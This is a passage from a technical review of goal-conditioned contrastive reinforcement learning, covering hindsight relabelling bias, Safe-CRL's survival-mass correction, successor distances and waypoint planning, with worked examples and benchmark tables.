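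A more serious problem is that the strict bound penalises any action the expert rarely takes, however safe it is. In the corridor, only about 5% of demonstrations start along the safe route. Unless the learner has more information about that first move, the safe route's worst-case occupancy is at most 0.05 · 0.68, or about 0.03. The short route's is about 0.95 · 0.47 = 0.45, because the expert usually moves forward there. An agent that followed the strict bound would therefore take the short route past the lava.

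CauCRL avoids this because its corridor model has built-in assumptions about how the grid works. In the model, every action except moving forward has a known, certain result, so turning towards the safe route carries no penalty. An unrecorded forward move can only land near the recorded outcomes. So CauCRL's good result in the corridor depends on these assumptions as well as on pessimism.

### Hindsight bias: the same error without a hidden variable

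HER, the relabelling method among the 2022 baselines, can also overrate a risky action, even when the demonstrator knows no more than the learner. Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, trace this to survivorship bias. If chance can stop the agent from reaching a goal, HER picks that goal in hindsight only when the agent happened to reach it.

Take the demonstrator who tosses a coin. Half of its forward moves end in the lava, but the recordings that HER relabels with position 1 as the goal are exactly those that got there. Schramm and colleagues give the size of the distortion:

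P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

Here P(g | …) is the chance that HER later picks g as the goal. For a successful forward move, the right-hand side is 0.5 · 1 / 0.5 = 1, so success looks certain. HER also keeps some of the original goals, which reduces the error.

Contrastive RL avoids this mistake by counting all the futures of a forward move, including those in the lava. Randomness alone does not bias its score, which is correctly 0.5 here.

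USHER corrects HER by mixing in goals drawn at random and reweighting the examples. If α is the share of random goals, each example has the weight

W = P(g | s, a) / [α · P(g | s, a) + (1−α) · P(g | s′)]

With α = 0.5, a successful forward move has a weight of 2/3 and a failed one a weight of 2. Successes make up 75% of the mixed examples, so their weighted share is 0.75 · 2/3 = 0.5, as it should be. The correction restores the recorded transition probabilities, which is no help if those are themselves misleading:

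| Estimated success of moving forward (truth: 0.5) | Expert who sees the wind | Demonstrator who tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive RL | 1 | 0.5 |
| HER, relabelled goals only | 1 | 1 |
| USHER | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case bound | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In a simulated driving task, HER learned to run a red light, while USHER waited for it to change. When a robot had to throw a ball with a 50% chance of wind, USHER succeeded in 75% of attempts and HER in 55%. On a real wheeled robot whose short path was blocked, USHER reached 6 of 10 goals and HER reached 4. The two methods did equally well on the Fetch arm tasks, where actions have deterministic results and HER has no bias to correct. USHER uses about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER.

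Schramm and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not extend to environments with hidden information. The throwing task had hidden information, because the wind stayed the same throughout each attempt, yet USHER still did well. But that robot learned from its own throws, which it chose without seeing the wind, whereas the corridor's expert used the wind to choose every move.

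## Safe-CRL: episodes that end in failure

In the windy example, the cart stayed in the lava after falling in, so the lava counted as part of its future. Many simulators instead end the episode as soon as a robot falls or hits something, so contrastive training treats the few states recorded before the failure as the agent's whole future. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li and colleagues show that this makes dangerous actions look better than they are. Their method, Safe-CRL, restores the missing information.

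### How a crash raises the score

In the theory behind contrastive RL, Eysenbach and colleagues define the value function over infinitely long trajectories, and the weights (1−γ)γ^(k−1) add up to 1 only if the trajectory never ends. If a recording has only L states after the anchor, their weights add up to 1−γ^L. The program still draws the anchor's positive from those L states, which in effect divides their weights by 1−γ^L so that they add up to 1 again.

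Suppose the cart's sprint now reaches position 1 at step 1 and ends in a crash at step 2. Walking works as before, and γ is 0.9.

| | Sprint | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| True occupancy of position 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Total weight of the recorded future | 0.1 | 1 |
| Occupancy after rescaling | 1.0 | 0.81 |

Position 1, the goal, is the only state in sprint's recorded future, so training gives it the full weight of 1. If the two actions are equally common anchors, the goal makes up 0.905 of the negatives. Sprint then scores 0.10 and walk scores −0.11, so the agent sprints. In the original example, the cart continued to position 2, and those later states reduced position 1's weight, so walk scored much higher. The crash raises sprint's estimate tenfold without adding any time at the goal.

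### Survival mass

Li and colleagues call the missing quantity the survival mass. It is the share of discounted future time that lies before a failure:

Z(s, a) = Σ (1−γ)γ^(k−1) · P(no failure by step k), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The true value of a goal counts only visits before the failure. With a reward of 1−γ for each step that lands on the goal without failing, and nothing after a failure, the value is

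Q(s, a) = Σ (1−γ)γ^(k−1) · P(the state k steps later is g, and no failure by step k)

This value splits into two factors:

1. Adding up Q over all possible goals gives Z, because an agent that has not failed is always in some state.
2. Dividing Q by Z therefore gives a distribution that adds up to 1. This is the normalised occupancy μ̄(g | s, a), which describes where the agent spends its time while it survives.
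3. Rearranging gives Q(s, a) = Z(s, a) · μ̄(g | s, a).

The product is 0.1 · 1.0 = 0.1 for sprint and 1 · 0.81 = 0.81 for walk, so it ranks the actions correctly.

Standard training does not quite learn μ̄ either, because it rescales each recording separately before averaging. Write μ̂ for the goal's discounted weight in one recording and Ẑ = 1−γ^L for that recording's own survival mass. Since Ẑ is never more than 1,

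average of μ̂/Ẑ ≥ average of μ̂ = Q(s, a)

The score represents the left-hand side, so contrastive training can overestimate a goal's value but never underestimate it. The overestimate would do no harm if it were equal for every action, but the factor 1/Ẑ is largest for the shortest recordings. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 when one state remains before the failure, 10.5 when ten remain, 1.6 when 100 remain and 1.05 when 300 remain.

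Li and colleagues expect this to cause two problems. The first arises early in training, when a robot falls often. Most recordings are then short, and training strongly reinforces the actions that led to the falls, so the policy repeats them and produces more short recordings. They call this catastrophic failure bootstrapping, which is unrelated to the bootstrapping in C-learning. The second problem is an agent that reaches its goal and then immediately crashes or falls.

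Bortkiewicz and colleagues had already seen this second behaviour in 2024. Their humanoid threw itself at the goal and fell when it got there, even with larger networks and plenty of data. They suspected that the agent was not optimising its objective effectively. Based on the survival mass, another possible explanation is that the agent optimised the objective well, but the objective placed too little value on staying upright.

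### Two corrections

To see what each correction does, suppose sprint crashes after position 1 only half the time, and otherwise the cart continues to position 2 and stays there. The true occupancies are 0.1 for position 1 and 0.45 for position 2, so the survival mass is 0.55. Standard training gives position 1 a weight of 1 in the crashed recordings and 0.1 in the others, which averages 0.55.

Safe-CRL weights each anchor's row of the InfoNCE loss by that recording's Ẑ. Here the crashed recordings get a weight of 0.1 and the others get 1. This lowers position 1's share to (0.1 · 1 + 1 · 0.1)/1.1 = 0.18, the correct normalised occupancy (0.1/0.55). The negatives keep their usual distribution.

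**Log survival mass.** The score still lacks the factor Z. Because the score is a logarithm, the policy update can restore this factor by adding log Z:

log [μ̄(g | s, a) / p₋(g)] + log Z(s, a) = log [Q(s, a) / p₋(g)]

For position 1, this turns 0.18 into 0.18 · 0.55 = 0.1, the true occupancy.

An extra four-layer network estimates Z. For each anchor, the program draws a delay from the geometric distribution and assigns a label of 1 if the agent had not failed by then and 0 otherwise. The network learns to predict this label from the state and action, and its best prediction is Z. Training needs no information about failures beyond the signal that ended the episode. Safe-CRL also keeps the penalty on InfoNCE's free offset.

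Row weighting alone does not fix the example of the cart whose sprint always crashes. All of sprint's recordings have the same weight, 0.1, which makes their loss ten times smaller but leaves its minimum in the same place. Sprint's normalised occupancy is still 1.0, so the agent still sprints. The log term lowers sprint's score by 2.3 and reverses the choice. The log term also handles actions that cause immediate failure. These actions have no future state to serve as a positive, so the program drops their rows and only the survival network is trained on these actions.

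In theory, the binary loss would need only one correction. If the program multiplied only the true pairs by Ẑ and left the shuffled pairs unchanged, the best odds would be Q/p₋, which already include the survival mass. InfoNCE cannot do this because it compares candidates only within a row. Li and colleagues use only InfoNCE, so their experiments do not test this option.

Another option is to record failure as a state that the agent never leaves. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for simulated tasks, says that the formal theory typically represents termination this way. Sprint's future would then have probability 0.1 at position 1 and 0.9 in the crashed state, which sum to 1. Li and colleagues decided against this option because many anchors would share the failure state, which complicates the choice of negatives, and because failure is not a valid goal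 to command. They did not support this argument with an experiment, so it is unclear how much Safe-CRL gains over this simpler fix.

### What the corrected agent wants

Even with the survival mass restored, a crash lowers the score only by reducing the time the agent spends at the goal. If the cart could only sprint or stand still at position 0, sprinting would have an occupancy of 0.1 at the goal and standing still would have none, so an agent with a perfectly corrected score would sprint and crash.

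Discounting also makes distant failures almost irrelevant. At γ = 0.99, log Z is −2.35 for an action followed by a fall ten steps later, but −0.05 if the fall comes 300 steps later. Li and colleagues distinguish their method from constrained reinforcement learning, which sets an explicit limit on expected harm and can cover harms that don't end the episode.

Like the score, the survival mass describes the collectors' average behaviour over all their commanded goals. The survival network doesn't take the goal as an input, so its prediction for an action is the same whether the agent is heading towards a pit or away from it.

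### Results on twelve tasks

Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with the deep contrastive RL of Wang and colleagues on twelve tasks. In two of them, a simple point robot or a car must reach a series of goals among fixed and moving hazards. In the other ten, an ant or a humanoid must reach a goal without falling, and four of these tasks also have pits. Both methods used γ = 0.99, episodes of up to 1,000 steps and five random seeds. The networks had eight layers in the point and car tasks and 64 in the rest.

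The researchers made falls more likely by lowering the ground friction from 1.0 to 0.6 and weakening the humanoid's joints. These changes probably explain most of the gap between the baseline's 22.2 steps at the goal in Humanoid Goal and the 649 that Wang and colleagues reported for their own humanoid task. When falls are rare, most recordings are long and the missing survival mass makes little difference.

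The table shows six of the twelve tasks. Goal coverage is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal at least once. Each cell gives the baseline's result first, then Safe-CRL's.

| Task | Steps at goal | Steps survived | Goal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Goal | 276.8 → 684.0 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant H-Maze | 390.6 → 413.0 | 587 → 796 | 58% → 54% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122.1 → 370.5 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
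| Humanoid Goal | 22.2 → 266.4 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.6 → 200.3 | 130 → 374 | 6% → 32% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8.2 → 474.1 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

Safe-CRL averaged more time at the goal and longer survival in all twelve tasks. The gain in time at the goal was small in Ant H-Maze and in the point and car tasks. In the point and car tasks, the goal moves as soon as the robot reaches it, so both methods recorded only about two steps at the goal per episode. Survival time is more informative for these tasks. It rose from 555 to 632 steps for the point robot and from 465 to 550 for the car. When the researchers kept the goal in place, the survival advantage shrank from 13.8% to 5.0% for the point robot and from 18.3% to 2.2% for the car.

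Goal coverage rose in seven tasks and fell in five. All five were ant tasks, and in three of them coverage fell by about ten percentage points. The ant reached its goal less often in these tasks but stayed much longer when it did. In Ant Big Maze, dividing time at the goal by coverage gives about 196 steps per successful episode for the baseline and about 715 for Safe-CRL. This is a good trade if the aim is time at the goal, but the baseline was better in these five tasks if the ant only needs to reach the goal once.

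Safe-CRL improved the humanoid's results on every measure in all four of its tasks, which fits the idea that short recordings had kept the baseline in a cycle of falls. Adding layers to the baseline had not broken that cycle. Safe-CRL with eight layers matched or outperformed the 64-layer baseline in all ten ant and humanoid tasks. Safe-CRL also improved with depth, and in Humanoid U-Maze it was still improving at 256 layers.

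### Which correction matters

To separate the effects of the two corrections, the researchers trained shallower networks (16 layers for the ant and humanoid) with three seeds. The table gives the average number of steps spent at the goal over the last tenth of training.

| Method | Humanoid Goal | Ant Big Maze | Ant Hardest Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.8 | 89.7 | 98.5 |
| Row weighting only | 28.3 | 91.4 | 113.2 |
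| Log survival mass only | 288.7 | 337.0 | 271.2 |
| Both | 297.0 | 352.9 | 313.0 |

The log term accounts for nearly all the improvement, as the cart example suggests. Adding row weighting to it raised the average in each task, but by less than the variation between seeds, so the evidence that row weighting helps is weak.

These results do not show that the log term works for the reason the theory gives, because any bonus for survival might help a robot that keeps falling over. Li and colleagues also tried multiplying log Z by 0.2 and by 5, although the theory requires a coefficient of exactly 1. Larger coefficients generally lengthened survival, but their effect on reaching goals varied between tasks, so the experiments don't show that a coefficient of 1 works best.

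The survival network was fairly easy to train and added 2.8% to the average training time. A 64-layer version brought no consistent benefit. The network's predictions rose along with actual survival during training. Learning Z by bootstrapping instead worked about as well in the ant tasks the researchers tried, but much worse for the car and the humanoid.

### Episodes that run out of time

A recording can also stop because the episode reached its time limit. *Gymnasium* calls this truncation, as opposed to termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached. A truncated agent could have continued, so its later future is unknown. Ordinary value learning can estimate the missing future. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does this by bootstrapping from the last state when a time limit ends an episode, but Monte Carlo contrastive RL has no such estimate.

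Safe-CRL's two corrections handle truncation differently. The row weight counts only the recorded states, so an anchor ten steps before the time limit gets the same low weight as one ten steps before a fall. The survival network counts any delay beyond the limit as survived.

The cart example shows why the second rule is needed and how it can go wrong. Suppose every episode stops after three steps. Walk's recording then contains position 0 twice and position 1 once, with weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. Position 1's normalised occupancy is 0.081/0.271 = 0.30. If the program counted the time limit as a failure, walk's value would be 0.081, and the agent would sprint and crash instead, because that has a value of 0.1. Safe-CRL gives walk a survival mass of 1 and a value of 0.30, so the agent walks. That value is still well below the true 0.81, because the recording misses most of the time at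 the goal.

Now suppose that walking also leads to a crash, at step 4. Its true value is then 0.081, so sprinting is slightly better. The recordings are the same as before, so Safe-CRL still gives walk 0.30. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can overestimate survival and suggest a correction from survival analysis, which Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also use to learn from recordings that stop before the event of interest.

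The problem is modest in their experiments because the episodes are long. With γ = 0.99, about 10% of the discounted future, averaged over all anchors, lies beyond the time limit in an episode that lasts all 1,000 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, the share would be about 63%.

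## Successor distances and waypoints: what the discount factor decides

All the cart examples so far used γ = 0.9. For a general γ, sprinting gives position 1 an occupancy of 1−γ, because the cart is there only at step 1. Walking gives it γ², because the cart arrives at step 3 and stays. These occupancies are equal when γ ≈ 0.618, the solution of γ² = 1−γ. Below that value the agent sprints through its goal, and above it the agent walks there and stops. The recordings and the goal are the same in both cases, so the choice of γ determines how much staying at the goal counts relative to arriving early.

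The discount factor also determines how much delay the agent will accept for a better chance of reaching its goal. Suppose an action brings the agent to its goal at step n with probability q, after which the agent stays there, and otherwise the agent never arrives. The occupancy is q·γ^(n−1), and the score is its logarithm, log q + (n−1)·log γ. Each extra step lowers the score by log(1/γ), while doubling q raises it by log 2. The agent will therefore accept a delay of at most log 2 / log(1/γ) steps in exchange for doubling its chance of success.

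| γ | Mean delay (steps) | Sprint's occupancy | Walk's occupancy | Cost of one extra step | Delay accepted to double the chance (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 693 |

Very small and very large discount factors both make training harder. If an agent arrives at step 500 and stays, the goal's occupancy is 0.0066 at γ = 0.99 but about 10⁻²³ at γ = 0.9, so training at γ = 0.9 would almost never draw that goal as a positive. At γ = 0.999 the occupancy is 0.61, but a wasted step changes the score by only 0.001, which errors in a trained network can easily hide.

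### Why the score is not a distance

The score falls as a goal gets further away in time, but flipping its sign does not give a valid distance. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Learning Temporal Distances* and propose a fix. They want a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so that the distance from s to g is never more than the distance from s to a waypoint w plus the distance from w to g. Shortest-path algorithms rely on this property to evaluate a long trip from its parts. The distance must also be zero from a state to itself and positive otherwise, but it may differ between the two directions.

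Consider a chain of states 1 → 2 → 3, in which the agent moves on by one state per step and stays at state 3. Let γ be 0.9 and let the three states be equally common anchors. Myers and colleagues include the present moment in the occupancy, so the delays here start at 0. State 2 then has an occupancy of 0.09 from state 1 and makes up 6.3% of the negatives. The negated scores are:

- −0.35 from state 1 to state 2
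- 0.004 from state 2 to state 3
- 0.11 from state 1 to state 3
- −0.46 from state 2 to itself

Two of these "distances" are negative, and the distance from state 2 to itself is not zero. The triangle inequality also fails, because the distance from state 1 to state 3 is 0.11, while the distances for the two parts of the trip add up to −0.35. These failures arise because the scores depend on how often the goal appears among the negative samples. State 2 is rare there, which raises every score for it and makes it appear close from every state.

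### The successor distance

The repair is to compare the score for reaching g from s with the score for g from g itself:

d(s, g) = f(g, g) − f(s, g) = log [μ(g | g) / μ(g | s)]

The frequency p(g) appears in both scores and cancels, so the distance compares an agent that starts at g, and stays there or comes back, with one that still has to get there. In the chain, the distance is 0.105 from state 1 to 2, 0.105 from 2 to 3 and 0.211 from 1 to 3, so the first two distances now add up to the third, up to rounding. If the agent can choose its policy, Myers and colleagues define the successor distance as the smallest value that any policy achieves.

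The formula has a simple meaning in terms of the hitting time H, the number of steps until the agent is first at g:

1. Before step H the agent spends no time at g.
2. At step H its state is exactly g, so from then on its future has the same distribution as the future of an agent that starts at g.
3. That future begins H steps late, which multiplies all its weights by γ^H. For a known H, the occupancy is therefore γ^H · μ(g | g).
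4. Averaging over H, with γ^H = 0 if the agent never arrives, gives μ(g | s) = E[γ^H] · μ(g | g).

The successor distance is therefore −log E[γ^H]. If the agent always takes exactly H steps, this equals H · log(1/γ), which is the number of steps in different units. (Myers and colleagues leave out the factor log(1/γ) when they discuss this case.)

The triangle inequality follows from imagining an agent that follows the best policy for w until it gets there, then switches to the best policy for g. The time taken to reach w doesn't affect what happens afterwards, so E[γ^H] for the whole trip is at least the product of its values for the trip to w and the trip from w to g. It may be larger, because the agent might pass through g on its way to w. The best policy for g does at least as well as this plan, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the inequality.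 The plan requires the agent to remember whether it has visited w, but for a single fixed goal some policy without memory always does as well.

In the chain, the two sides are equal because every trip to state 3 passes through state 2. Myers and colleagues also analyze a fork, where state 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability and both lead to state 4. At γ = 0.9, the distance from 1 to 4 is 0.21, but the distance from 1 to 2 is 0.80 because the agent misses state 2 half the time. A planner that required state 2 as a waypoint would greatly overestimate the length of the trip.

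### Whole states and partial goals

Step 2 of the derivation works only if the goal is a complete state. The cart's goal is just a position, and the cart can be there in two different conditions, passing through or at rest. Counting the present moment, at γ = 0.9:

| | E[γ^H] | Occupancy of position 1 | Occupancy divided by E[γ^H] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Walk | 0.729 | 0.729 | 1 |

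The numbers in the last column differ between the two rows, so the identity does not hold. An agent that maximises E[γ^H] therefore sprints, while one that maximises occupancy walks.

The conflict disappears once the goal includes the cart's motion. Sprinting never reaches the goal "position 1, at rest", so walking is better at every γ, while only sprinting reaches "position 1, at full speed". When the goal is a complete state and the policy after the action is fixed, the occupancies of two actions differ only through E[γ^H], so the action that is best for arriving is also best for time spent at the goal.

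Experimenters rarely specify goals that completely. In the locomotion tasks that Park and colleagues use, the simulated ant's state has 29 numbers and its goal has two, the coordinates of its body. The humanoid's state has 268 numbers and its goal has three. A single photograph of a goal also leaves out speed. For goals like these, γ still determines whether the agent arrives quickly or arrives in a state that lets it stay.

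### Building the inequality into the network

A trained score obeys the triangle inequality only approximately, if at all, so Myers and colleagues use a network whose form guarantees it. Their one-step method writes the score as c(g) − d(s, a, g), where c is a free function of the goal and d is the distance that satisfies the inequality. To compute d, the network adds the ordinary distance between one pair of codes to the largest positive difference between the entries of another pair. The second term lets d differ between the two directions. The method trains the score with the symmetric InfoNCE loss and then discards c. A two-step method trains ordinary inner-product codes and then fits d to differences between their scores.

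The guarantee helps when no recording covers a whole trip. In an earlier example, the cart went from position 0 to 1 in some recordings and from 1 to 2 in others, so the optimal Monte Carlo score for going from 0 to 2 was minus infinity. The new network cannot represent that score, because it has short distances for both parts and the distance for the whole trip must therefore be short too.

It may also help with collectors who start walking and then give up. Training shuffles the actions attached to the goal state, which makes the distance to a waypoint independent of the action taken there. The triangle inequality then applies to every action at the waypoint, including the one that carries on to the goal. However, the loss still pulls the estimate towards the collectors' average behaviour, while the network's form pulls it towards the best combination of recorded pieces. The theory does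 not determine where between the two a trained network ends up.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the researchers recorded four types of one-way paths and asked for trips that combined them. Their method reached about 80% of the goals, against about 50% for the best earlier method. They then used the six AntMaze datasets, with these success rates in percent:

| Dataset | One-step | Two-step | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive RL (InfoNCE) |
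|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 90.3 | 97.0 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| umaze-diverse | 90.3 | 90.5 | 80.1 | 77.6 |
| medium-play | 78.0 | 72.3 | 76.5 | 72.6 |
| medium-diverse | 83.0 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| large-play | 68.0 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 48.6 |
| large-diverse | 74.5 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 54.1 |

The one-step method gains most over contrastive RL in the largest maze, where combining recordings should matter most. TD InfoNCE, which combines them by bootstrapping, had not clearly beaten contrastive RL there. Quasimetric RL uses the same kind of network but assumes that actions have deterministic results, so the one-step method's lead over it is some evidence that the successor distance itself contributes to the gain.

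The lead over contrastive RL is less certain because contrastive RL's figures for the four larger datasets are again identical to those of the smaller 2022 networks. But Myers and colleagues say they matched model sizes. Their proofs cover only a finite set of states, and the distance from one state to another is infinite if the agent can never reach the second from the first.

### A taste for gambles

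An agent that maximises E[γ^H] does not necessarily minimise its average travel time, E[H]. At γ = 0.9, arriving in exactly 10 steps is worth 0.9^10 = 0.349. An even chance of arriving in 1 step or in 100 is worth 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.9^100 = 0.450, so the agent prefers the gamble even though it takes 50.5 steps on average. Arriving in 100 steps is worth barely more than never arriving, so almost all of the gamble's value comes from the chance of arriving in 1 step.

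More generally, γ^H is convex in H, so spreading out the arrival time around the same average always raises the expected value of γ^H. The gamble is worth as much as a certain arrival in 7.6 steps at γ = 0.9, and in 39 steps at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, the agent still prefers a variable arrival time to a certain one with the same average, but it prefers a certain arrival in 10 steps to this gamble. Its preference between those two options switches at γ ≈ 0.926.

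The discount factor matters even for an agent that knows the risks exactly. In the windy corridor, the safe route has the higher true occupancy at γ = 0.99, but the short route has the higher true occupancy below γ ≈ 0.976. At those lower values, the agent would walk past the lava to save 26 steps.

If distance is measured by the average number of steps to the goal instead of with a discount, any chance of never arriving makes it infinite, however small that chance is. An action that fails once in a million attempts then looks as bad as one that always fails. Akella (2023) argues in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that many distance-learning methods avoid this problem only by assuming that the agent always reaches its goal.

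*ChronoSRL* (2026) gives an example of what goes wrong under that assumption. Two actions both take exactly 200 steps when they succeed, but one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. A model trained to predict arrival times from successful attempts alone predicts 200 for both. Their values of E[γ^H] at γ = 0.99 are 0.121 and 0.013, so an agent should accept a delay of up to 219 steps for the more reliable action. *ChronoSRL* notes that even among actions that always succeed, the average arrival time determines the value only if the time does not vary, again because γ^H is convex in H.

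### Predicting when the agent arrives

Akella's method, Distributional NCE, predicts a probability for each future time step instead of one distance. It trains a classifier with a separate output for each delay up to a limit, plus one for all longer delays. The output for a given delay estimates how likely the agent is to be at the goal after exactly that many steps, relative to how common the goal is among random states.

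If the cart sprints, its probability of being at position 1 is 1 at step 1 and 0 afterwards. If it walks, the probability is 0 at steps 1 and 2, and 1 from step 3 on. Multiplying the probability at each step k by (1−γ)γ^(k−1) and summing over all steps gives the occupancy for any γ, so in principle an engineer could change γ after training, as long as the model has a separate output for each delay that matters.

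Akella found that Distributional NCE solved every simulated robot task, while regression on distances failed at almost all of them. Distributional NCE also beat ordinary contrastive RL and C-learning on all but the easiest tasks. A network with the same number of outputs but the ordinary contrastive loss did not match it, so the gain came from predicting separate times and not just from a larger output layer. Predictions for different times should be consistent, because being at the goal in ten steps means being at some state in five steps and at the goal five steps later. Training the network for consistency across several steps almost always helped, but a one-step version sometimes hurt.

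Akella also reports that maximising the probability of the goal gives an agent little incentive to reach it sooner. This is consistent with the occupancy values at γ = 0.99, where an agent that reaches the goal at step 10 instead of step 20 and then stays there raises its occupancy only from 0.83 to 0.91.

Survival Value Learning, an earlier 2026 method that Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues extend, models only the first arrival. It uses survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. A network predicts the hazard, the probability that the agent arrives at a given step if it has not arrived before. Multiplying the probabilities of not arriving at each step so far gives the probability that the agent has not yet arrived.

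Hazard estimates make good use of recordings that stop early. Suppose ten recordings start with the same action. Three end after step 2 without reaching the goal, four reach it at step 3, and three continue to step 5 without reaching it. Only seven recordings include step 3, so the hazard there is 4/7, or 57%. Dividing the four successes by all ten recordings would give 40%, as if the three short recordings had failed.

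With a reward of −1 for every step until arrival, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = −Σ γ^t · P(the agent has not arrived by step t) = −(1 − E[γ^T]) / (1−γ)

where the sum starts at t = 0 and T is the arrival time. This value rises in a straight line with E[γ^T], so an agent that maximises it has exactly the taste for gambles described above. Charging the agent for every step sounds like minimising travel time, but the discount prevents that.

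The value also doesn't depend on what happens after arrival, which is why the humanoid lunges. The fastest way to a target is often to push at full strength throughout, which control theorists call bang-bang control. Survival Reinforcement Learning, the extended method, counters this by requiring the agent to match k goals in a row. It trains on k consecutive positions from a recording and updates the policy using the commanded goal repeated k times. With k = 2, the cart's sprint never counts as arriving, whatever γ is, whereas a score based on occupancy rules it out only when γ is above 0.618.

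Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time at the goal:

average time at goal ≥ (1 − p) · (episode length − average arrival time)

Here p is the highest probability, over all time steps, that an agent is outside the goal after completing its k steps there. If the agent takes 200 of 1,000 steps to arrive and p is 0.25, it is at the goal for at least 600 steps on average. The bound does not guarantee that p is small, but in the experiments p fell as training reduced the arrival time. The effect of k depends on the robot. In one ant maze, k = 1 was enough for the ant to reach the goal and stay there, while the humanoid and an arm pushing an object needed a larger k.

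### Reaching further with several jumps

Building a tower of blocks takes hundreds of steps. Park and colleagues tried to extend the horizon of ordinary contrastive RL on their long tasks by raising γ. Success rates were low at γ = 0.99, and raising it to 0.995 or 0.999 did not close the gap to their own method. They suggest that a large γ makes near and distant goals harder to tell apart, which fits the small per-step values in the table above.

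Short recordings may be another reason. The episodes for the eight-cube tower last 500 steps. At γ = 0.999, 61% of the delays drawn from the first state would land beyond the end of the episode, so a larger γ requires future states that the recordings do not contain.

The C-Slerp method keeps γ at 0.99 and chains several geometric jumps. Each jump goes from a state to a later one after a geometrically distributed delay, drawn the same way as when choosing a positive. K waypoints between the current state and the goal make K+1 jumps, with a mean total length of (K+1)/(1−γ) steps. At γ = 0.99, five jumps average 500 steps, although the network trains only on single jumps, which average 100.

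A single jump at γ = 0.998 would also average 500 steps, but its most likely length is one step and its standard deviation is 500. The total for the five jumps is most likely about 400 steps, with a standard deviation of 222. A chain can therefore represent a long distance more precisely than one long jump.

### Where the waypoints come from

C-Slerp infers which states the agent probably passed through, given that it started at s and ended at g. The probability of a sequence of waypoints is proportional to the product of the probabilities of its jumps. These probabilities describe the agent's recorded behaviour, so the waypoints lie on routes it tends to take, which may not be the fastest. The probabilities are also higher for places where the agent lingers, an effect that the successor distance divides out.

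Three assumptions turn this into a formula:

1. The score for a jump from u to v, ψ(u)ᵀRψ(v), equals the log density ratio plus one constant. Here ψ is the code of a state, with length 1, and R is the learned rotation that lets the two directions differ.
2. The codes of future states are spread evenly over the sphere, so no region of it is more likely than another in advance.
3. Each jump depends only on where it starts, and the sampled waypoints stay close to their average directions.

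The second assumption is only approximately true for a real network, although InfoNCE pushes codes apart. The third depends on how widely the waypoints scatter, which Park and colleagues control by multiplying the entropy of the waypoint distribution by a weight α. Their original objective has α = 1, which with codes of 128 numbers would scatter the waypoints far too widely for the approximation. In practice, the program tunes α so that waypoints typically fall about 13 degrees from their average direction in the locomotion tasks. The approximation is reasonable at that level, but the waypoints then trace roughly one best route rather than the full range of possible routes.

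Under these assumptions no extra network is necessary. Multiplying a code by Rᵀ gives the direction in which the network expects the state one jump later. The waypoints follow in four steps:

1. Rotate the goal's code back by K+1 jumps, and think of waypoint i as rotated back by i jumps. This removes the movement that the network expects anyway.
2. The score of each jump is now the cosine of the angle between two neighbouring points.
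3. With both ends fixed, the sum of these cosines is largest when the points divide the shortest arc between the ends into equal parts. Computer graphics programmers know this construction as spherical linear interpolation, or slerp.
4. Rotate waypoint i forward again by i jumps.

In symbols, the average direction of waypoint i is (Rᵀ)^i · slerp(ψ(s), R^(K+1)ψ(g), i/(K+1)).

In a small example, the codes lie on a circle and one jump moves a code forward by 30 degrees. The current state is at 0 degrees and the goal is at 80. With K = 2 waypoints, the three jumps should cover 90 degrees, so rotating the goal back by that amount puts it at −10. The waypoints divide the arc from 0 to −10 at −3.3 and −6.7 degrees, and rotating them forward by 30 and 60 degrees puts them at 26.7 and 53.3. Each jump then covers 26.7 degrees, 3.3 less than expected, which splits the 10-degree mismatch equally among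 the three jumps.

### How many waypoints, and which one to follow

To choose K, the program checks how well each number of jumps predicts the goal. It rotates the current code forward by K+1 jumps and takes the inner product with the goal's code:

ℓ_K = ψ(s)ᵀR^(K+1)ψ(g)

It then draws K from a softmax over these values divided by 0.1. On the circle, one, two, three and four jumps predict angles of 30, 60, 90 and 120 degrees. The goal is at 80 degrees, so the inner products are 0.64, 0.94, 0.98 and 0.77. The resulting probabilities are 2% for no waypoints, 36% for one, 56% for two and 6% for three.

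This rule treats predictions as equally certain for any number of jumps. Park and colleagues' derivation implies that the average code of a future state shrinks with each jump, because the future becomes less certain, but the program rescales every prediction to length 1. Repeated rotation also eventually returns to its starting point, so on the circle, fifteen jumps would fit the goal as well as three. The program limits this problem by allowing at most four jumps in the block tasks, five in most locomotion tasks and ten in the longest maze.

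Every ten steps, the program chooses K, draws the waypoints and selects a target for the policy. For each waypoint and the final goal, the policy proposes an action, and the ordinary state-action score estimates whether the agent can get there. That score comes from backward InfoNCE, whose free term depends only on the goal. The program selects the furthest candidate with a score of at least 0.4, or the first waypoint if none qualifies.

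Here the program compares goals as well as actions, so scores for different candidates are comparable only if this free term is roughly the same for all of them. The fixed length of the codes keeps the scores in a common range but does not remove the term.

### Stacking cubes

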